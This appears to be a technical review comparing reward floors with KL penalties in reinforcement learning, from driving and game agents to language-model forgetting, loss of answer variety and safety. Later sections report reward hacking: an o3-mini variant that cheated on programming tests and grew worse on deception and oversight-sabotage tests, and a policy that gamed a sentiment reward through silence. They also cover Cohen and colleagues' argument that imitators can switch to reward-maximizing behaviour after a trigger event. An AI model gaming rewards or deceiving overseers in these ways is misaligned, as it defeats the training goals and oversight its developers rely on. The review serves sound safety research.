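Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Constrained Behavior Cloning*, compared a floor on reward with a limit on divergence. They first illustrated the effect of a floor with a grid world in which a wall with two doors separates the agent from two exits, worth 50 and 100 points. The demonstration goes through the lower door, as the developer wants, but ends at the 50-point exit.

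With a floor of 60 or 80 points, the agent used the lower door and then went to the 100-point exit. With a floor of 40, it copied the whole demonstration and earned 50. It could have earned twice as much and still used the preferred door, but the objective did not reward points above the floor. Wang and colleagues accept this because they assume every policy above the floor is good enough.

In the next experiments, the agent balanced a pendulum on a cart, and a single demonstration showed the pendulum being balanced away from the center. The task reward did not depend on position. With one pendulum, the reward-floor method learned the demonstrated position faster and more steadily than the divergence-limit method. With a double pendulum, only the reward-floor method learned it. In a car-racing simulator, both methods produced smoother steering than reward maximization alone, but the divergence-limit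 method still produced some abrupt corrections.

These results favor the reward floor, but the researchers used the same divergence limit throughout, and a better-chosen limit might have done as well.

Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite arrangement in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*. They wanted a virtual race driver for testing car setups in simulation. It has to be as fast as possible, but also drive enough like a professional for the test to predict how a real driver would handle the car. They maximize progress along the track while keeping an imitation reward above a minimum. This reward falls as the car moves away from a reference line.

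| Method | Lap time (seconds) | Average distance from the reference line (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on imitation | 66.23 | 0.29 |
| Fixed weight on following the line | 66.96 | 0.45 |
| Fixed weight on adversarial style reward | 66.78 | 0.13 |
| No imitation reward | 67.21 | 0.77 |

The policy without an imitation reward was the slowest, so imitation seems to have helped the optimizer find fast laps as well as human-like ones. The adversarial style reward produced the closest imitation but made laps half a second slower, in a sport where less than 0.2 seconds usually separates the two fastest qualifiers. Ju and colleagues searched over weights for this reward twice without matching their own best laps, and found that changing the weight gave them little control over the trade-off between speed and imitation.

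With the same settings on two other tracks, the floor continued to work well, while the results with fixed weights varied from track to track. But the new method also predicts the car's path a short way ahead and rewards the predicted progress and imitation, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

Reward is a sensible objective here because lap time is very close to what the team wants, and small gains matter. In one comparison, the human driver lifted off the throttle too early before two corners, and the policy didn't copy the mistake. If training had only required the car to stay under a maximum lap time, there would have been no incentive to correct the mistake once the car was fast enough.

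Constraints of this kind don't always work on a different robot. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trains a policy to maximize reward while limiting jerky motion, with separate limits for the upper and lower body. The policy works on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. According to the paper, constraint settings suited to four-legged robots often make humanoids overcautious or keep training from converging, because far fewer humanoid policies satisfy them.

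### Near-optimal reward with other objectives

ConsMimic's floor has the same form as the one in DOMiNO, a method for learning many different ways to do a task. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) trains a set of policies to differ as much as possible in the states they visit, while each earns at least $\alpha$ times the best value. One policy maximizes reward alone and provides the estimate of the best value, so DOMiNO needs no separate warm-up. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a reward for standing, a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping.

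Fixed weights did badly at this. As Zahavy and colleagues increased the weight on reward, the policies jumped from very diverse and useless to very good and nearly identical. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three sets of policies have these scores:

| Set | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | 1.00 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Most diverse | 0 | 1.00 |

The compromise scores higher than the first set only if reward has less than a third of the total weight, and higher than the last set only if reward has more than 51% of it. These conditions can't both hold, so no fixed weight selects the compromise, but a reward floor of 0.9 does. The exact KL problem has no such gaps because it is convex, whereas the problem of maximizing diversity is not.

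An adaptive multiplier could jump between the extremes too, as in the earlier example of a varied and a repetitive policy. But in the experiments, changing $\alpha$ moved the trade-off smoothly, perhaps because a network's behavior changes gradually during training.

The variety was useful when conditions changed. The researchers altered the walker's body or surroundings, gave each of ten policies ten trials and kept the best policy. It did about as well as a single policy trained only for reward when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward when they were large. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (2023) builds on the same formulation for robot navigation.

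TGRL (teacher-guided reinforcement learning) uses a stricter floor. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, consider a student that can ask a teacher for the right action in any situation. The student maximizes task reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. It also has to earn at least as much task reward as a second policy, which trains alongside it on reward alone. If the penalty starts with weight $w$, the multiplier reduces it to

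$$\frac{w}{1 + \lambda}.$$

When the student falls behind the second policy, $\lambda$ rises and the teacher's influence shrinks. (The published pseudocode has the wrong sign for this update, but the formula in the text is correct.)

A maze example shows why a student may need to stop imitating its teacher. A goal and a trap swap places at random, and only the teacher can see which is which. Touching a button reveals this to the student, but the teacher never touches it because it can already see where the goal is. A student that imitates perfectly therefore reaches the goal half the time, and it can learn to use the button only from the reward.

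Shenfeld and colleagues report that TGRL matched or beat earlier methods without tuning for each task. In the hardest task, a robot hand had to turn a pen using only touch. TGRL requires training two policies, and it treats imitation as a way to learn faster, not as something to preserve. If the second policy reaches the highest possible reward, the student has to match that reward, and the teacher can then only influence which of the highest-reward policies the student learns.

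### Human-like play in Diplomacy

In games, imitation can help an agent cooperate with people. An agent that trains by self-play learns what works with copies of itself. Its self-play score can be a very poor proxy for its score with people when they follow different conventions.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need allies to win. Behavior cloning from human games gives an agent human conventions but not human strength. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that cloned policies play worse than the people they imitate, in chess and Go as well as Diplomacy. Its remedy builds on piKL, a search algorithm that gives each player $i$ the objective

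$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score and $\tau_i$ is the cloned human policy. This is the weighted-sum form, so if the other players' policies are fixed, the best response is an exponential tilt of the human policy. If one move is worth 0.01 more than another, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 1.1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.001$.

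For the version of Diplomacy without messages, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) measures strength by average score over 700 games against the cloned policy, and human-likeness by accuracy in predicting people's moves in 226 recorded games. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned policy and scored much higher. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it outperformed search without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy.

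A small penalty improved both measures, probably because the opponents played like people and an agent that expects human moves can plan better responses. The result might differ against opponents that don't play like people. The first result also shows that an agent can move away from a cloned policy without becoming a worse model of people, because the clone makes mistakes that people don't.

### Driving among people

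Traffic has conventions too. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, so a reward for arriving safely doesn't favor either side. Keeping agents close to human driving can make them follow the convention people use. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) trained agents by self-play with a penalty for departing from human behavior. They performed about as well as agents trained without the penalty and drove much more like people. *SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small human dataset with a large pretrained model of human driving as the reference.

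In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data such a penalty needs. They trained a reference policy to imitate recorded driving, then trained a new policy by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The penalty was forward KL, applied in the situations the new policy encountered.

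The table shows results from simulations in which the surrounding cars replay recorded human driving. A trip is successful if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | Human data | Successful trips | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
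| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, with fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. In the run the researchers examined, the remaining collisions were also milder, with the share of impacts above 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the penalty roughly doubled how often cars left the road, and with only ten minutes of human data, fewer trips succeeded than with none. A poor reference can therefore do harm even when it is meant to improve coordination.

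The replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the trained policy does, so some collisions are almost impossible to avoid. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault collision rate was 2.1% to 2.8%. The researchers did not test the policies on real roads.

The penalty also made trips slower, averaging 64 time steps compared with 38 for self-play alone. The reward doesn't directly depend on speed, but discounting makes an early arrival worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, arriving after 38 steps is worth 30% more than arriving after 64. People usually want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as satisficing. A reward floor would capture that preference directly, by requiring enough successful trips and then making the driving as humanlike as possible. Their experiments used a weighted penalty, so they don't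 show how well a floor would work.

Self-play alone scored 0.680 on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Adding the penalty with 30 minutes of data raised the score to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitation model scored 0.755, even though it completed far fewer trips.

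## What survives of the reference's behavior and values

A penalty for departing from human driving kept the self-play agents closer to human conventions. Chatbot developers similarly hope that keeping a model near its reference will preserve its skills, such as translation and arithmetic. They may also want to preserve the variety of the reference's answers and its values, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests. The evidence that staying close to the reference preserves these things is strongest for skills and weakest for values.

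### Skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then tested unrelated skills, such as general knowledge and coding for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all after training on math.

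The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small image network that could recognize clothing and tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Reverse KL explained 93%, and no measure of how far the network's weights moved explained more than 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

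The digit task has many perfect solutions, because any even digit counts as a correct label for an image of an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect solution closest to the original network and used it to generate labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The calculated solution is a reward-floor solution because it is the closest to the original network among those that meet a floor of 100% accuracy.

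The researchers measured closeness by forward KL, whereas the usual reward-floor form minimizes reverse KL. Forward KL is infinite for every perfectly accurate policy, because the original network gives wrong labels some probability. But as the floor approaches 100%, the closest policy under either measure approaches the original network with its wrong answers removed.

This result comes only from the small network, but a similar experiment exists for language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from the original model and trained it on the correct ones. The correct answers are samples from the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original model, at least on prompts where the model got something right. The paper compared this method with supervised training on a larger model's correct answers and with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.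 The table shows results after training on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | Forward KL from the original (nats) | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| | a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
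| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |

Training on the model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting. The trained models didn't reach the reward-floor objective's solution, so this result doesn't refute the objective. If the original model is right half the time, removing its wrong answers moves it only 0.69 nats in reverse KL, but the Llama model ended up 39 nats away in forward KL. Repeated training on a few fixed samples probably moved it much further than the objective required.

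The table also shows that KL is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. For both models, the supervised run with the smaller KL forgot more. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. After GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles, the Qwen model was 34.9 nats from the original but had lost less than a point on other tasks.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

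Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself as it trains. Two on-policy methods kept the model closer to the original than two methods that used fixed data, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues similarly found that most of the forgetting disappeared when they generated new supervised data at the start of each pass instead of only once.

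*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. GRPO makes no reward-driven update when all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward, as happens when the model gets them all right or all wrong. Supervised training pushes the model toward the given answer even on those prompts.

The explanations overlap more than they compete. If training equally reinforces all the answers a model samples from itself, the expected update is zero even without GRPO's comparison between answers. This may be why models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks the comparison also forgot little in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although they learned less.

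An explicit KL penalty seems to contribute little to this protection. In a sequence of seven image-and-text tasks, Lai and colleagues measured a final average accuracy of 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, but the run without it was unstable and needed several restarts. With step-by-step reasoning, the model trained without the penalty fell from 86.6 to 74.2 on a test for imagined objects, while the model trained with it improved to 88.5. Chen and colleagues also found that the penalty had little effect, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

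Average scores can hide the loss of a single skill. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on one narrow subject at a time. One model reached 99.8% accuracy on questions from medical books but lost 67% of its original score on counting objects in pictures. Gains on other tests kept the averages nearly flat. A KL penalty measured on the training prompts reduced the losses, but the worst was still 36%. Text-only models forgot far less.

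### Variety

A model can keep its skills but lose most of the ways it used them. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a model built to solve database problems in five styles used a single style for most of its answers after GRPO training with a reverse KL penalty. A forward KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

The exact tilt would have preserved the relative odds of equally rewarded answers, so something else must have caused the collapse. A small difference in accuracy between styles may have been the cause. Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and they give correct answers 90% and 91% of the time. A policy that could remove the wrong answers from each style would use the better style 50.3% of the time. But if training can change only how often the model uses each style, training with a reverse KL penalty and $\beta = 0.001$ multiplies the better style's odds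 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With forward KL and the same $\beta$, the model still uses the worse style 4.8% of the time.

Ordinary gradient training reduces variety even when correct answers earn the same reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Removing the wrong answer would leave the rarer correct one with a 20% share. If training instead adjusts each answer's score directly in small steps, that share falls to about 3% by the time accuracy reaches 99%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest accurate policy, but their proof assumes that each update projects the policy completely onto the accurate answers, and a small gradient step doesn't do that.

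*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces mode collapse to the objective of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes gain no extra advantage. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves some variety when the original model is already capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy. When the original model is weak, the penalty can hinder learning.

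Models often lose much of the variety in their answers before reinforcement learning starts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to each prompt varied in meaning, for successive versions of Olmo 3, an open language model. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

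| Version | Supervised training | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so these results don't test how well one works. But they show that the choice of reference matters, because a penalty toward the supervised Think model would have preserved its already narrow range of answers.

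Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on a coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. Questions about contested values have no single correct answer to justify the narrowing, and the Think model lost 78% of its variety on them.

### A value that few prompts test

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with something harmful, and the reference complies with such requests 1% of the time. If training raises compliance to 99%, the KL divergence on that prompt is

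$$0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 4.50 \text{ nats}.$$

If nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is only 0.0045 nats, less than 1% of the 0.531-nat budget in the four-response example. It would also be hard to detect. With as much sampling noise as in the ambiguous-question example, a developer would need about 62,000 responses just to bring the standard error down to 0.0045 nats.

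A small average divergence therefore permits the change, but whether the optimal policy makes it depends on the reward. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies the odds of compliance by 9,801, so the harmful answer must score about $9.2\beta$ higher than the refusal. At $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.46 points is enough, and a reward model that favors helpful-sounding answers could easily produce one. If the two answers score the same, the optimal policy leaves compliance at 1%. The same is true of the KL-budget and reward-floor forms.

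A neural network's behavior can also change in situations that the reward doesn't cover. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model scored worse on tests for deception about its tools and sabotage of oversight. A comparison model that did not learn to cheat improved on both.

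There is little direct evidence on whether keeping such a model close to an aligned reference would preserve its honesty. The closest experiment may be in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The main directions of the parameter updates shifted much more in training runs that led to cheating than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean reference delayed cheating on math problems and better preserved performance. But this method doesn't restrict the distance between policies, and the experiments measured mathematical reasoning, not honesty.

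Chen and colleagues included two safety tests when measuring which skills a model might forget. Reinforcement learning did well on the overall average, but a model can have a good average even if it has lost a particular value or skill. Xu proves that rewarding randomness keeps slight changes in scores from causing sudden changes in the policy, but this reward doesn't favor the reference's values over others.

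### Protecting rarely tested values

One remedy is to limit the divergence on every prompt. A limit of 0.1 nats would keep compliance with the harmful request to about 8%. But KL can be the same for a harmful change and a useful one. Learning to solve a math problem 99% of the time instead of 1% also takes 4.5 nats, so the same limit would block that improvement.

A separate floor on safety avoids this conflict, whether the main objective is reward or closeness to the reference. The developer has to average safety over harmful prompts only. In the example, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts falls from 99% to 1%, but the share across all prompts falls only from 99.999% to 99.901%, which still meets a floor of 99.9%. Such a floor protects only values that the developer has thought of and can score reliably.

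Developers can also choose the prompts on which they measure divergence. If half of those prompts test the refusal, the same change in compliance adds 2.25 nats to the average instead of 0.0045. Developers need examples of the behavior they want to protect, but they don't need to score it.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues found that even meaningless text can help preserve a model's skills. They generated 1,280 sequences of 2,048 random tokens and recorded the original model's next-token predictions at each position. During training, they penalized the new model for predicting differently. They measured the difference using a distance that treats tokens with similar internal representations as close, rather than using KL. Across three subjects and three model sizes, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. In one comparison, the largest loss was 3.5% with random text and 14.1%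 with a curated set of real examples.

They did not test whether random text preserves refusals. According to their theory, random text can prevent side effects of training, but protecting abilities close to the training task requires relevant examples. Training a chatbot to be more helpful directly tends to weaken its refusals, so a developer would probably need realistic harmful requests in addition to random text.

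### When the reference is a learned imitation

A chatbot's reference policy is only a model of how people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy kept close to such a model can still behave in ways that the people the model imitates never would.

Imitation keeps the forward KL divergence from the person to the imitator small, but safety requires a small divergence in the other direction, from the trained policy to the person. Suppose a person never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is just 0.01 nats. But a policy identical to the imitator has infinite divergence from the person, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

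Cohen and colleagues then prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives shorter explanations more weight. Any explanation that fits the data so far can be extended with a rule to maximize reward once some new kind of event has happened. The extended explanation makes the same predictions as the original until that event, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the original. It has less weight only because it is longer, and each extra bit halves its weight.

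If the extra rule takes 30 bits, the imitator gives reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least $2^{-30}$ after the event. A policy that always switches to that behavior diverges from the imitator by at most $30 \log 2$, or 21 nats, however long it continues. More data on the person helps only by ruling out some of the simple events that could trigger the switch, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

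An experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a pretrained language model, as the reference. The trained policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's side, and the reward was how positive the student sounded to a sentiment classifier. The policy had a hard budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used very little more. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred Mixtral's own conversations to the trained policy's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

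A low average per token is a poor guide to how far a whole conversation can depart from normal. The 20-nat budget is less than 0.08 nats per token, yet the 20-nat policy was silent even more often when the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of repeated silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy is further from people than from Mixtral. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not measure the frequency. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of imitation errors, because the reward function was poor and, even with a perfect imitator, 10 nats would have allowed some very unusual behavior.

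The researchers point out that nobody could build the imitator their theorem describes. They also point out that silence would be simple in the theory because it maximizes reward, but was in fact simple for other reasons. They argue that if even an ideally careful imitator has this weakness, developers should expect it in real models as those models improve.

Another reply is to require less reward. Suppose the imitator's ordinary behavior earns an average reward of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a bell-shaped distribution. Some extreme behavior earns the maximum of 1 and has a probability of $e^{-20}$, or about 1 in 485 million. A KL budget of 20 nats lets the policy choose the extreme behavior every time. With a reward floor of 0.55 instead, the policy closest to the imitator diverges from it by only about 0.5 nats and shows the extreme behavior about 3 times in 100,000, which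 is still about 13,000 times as often as the imitator does. A KL budget of 0.5 nats would give the same protection.

Cohen and colleagues prefer to change the imitator. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the behavior it imitates assigns to it. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time.

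If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced this imitator and showed that it makes limited requests for help, and that events extremely unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. But nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator well with a large neural network.

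### When the reference is at fault

An imitator can also be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines references whose predicted range of actions becomes far too narrow, which makes the KL penalty grow very large and disrupts training. Suppose the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean differs from the reference's by 1. The reverse KL is 0.5 nats if the reference has the same standard deviation, but 97 nats if the reference's standard deviation is 0.1. Training with a reward floor would then push the policy strongly toward a prediction that has no basis in the data.

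A perfect imitator reproduces the faults of the people it imitates. Suppose the reference complies with 20% of harmful requests, and the reward doesn't distinguish between complying and refusing. The exact tilt then keeps compliance at 20%. Reducing it to 1% would take only 0.18 nats on those prompts, so the KL limit is hardly an obstacle. The fault persists because nothing in the objective favors removing it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues note that their own method, like every other method that keeps a model near its reference, doesn't check whether the reference's behavior was safe.

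A developer who knows about the fault can add a safety floor, or correct the reference first and then keep the model close to the corrected version. Correcting the reference with supervised fine-tuning is risky, because that method caused most of the forgetting in these experiments and, in Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety.
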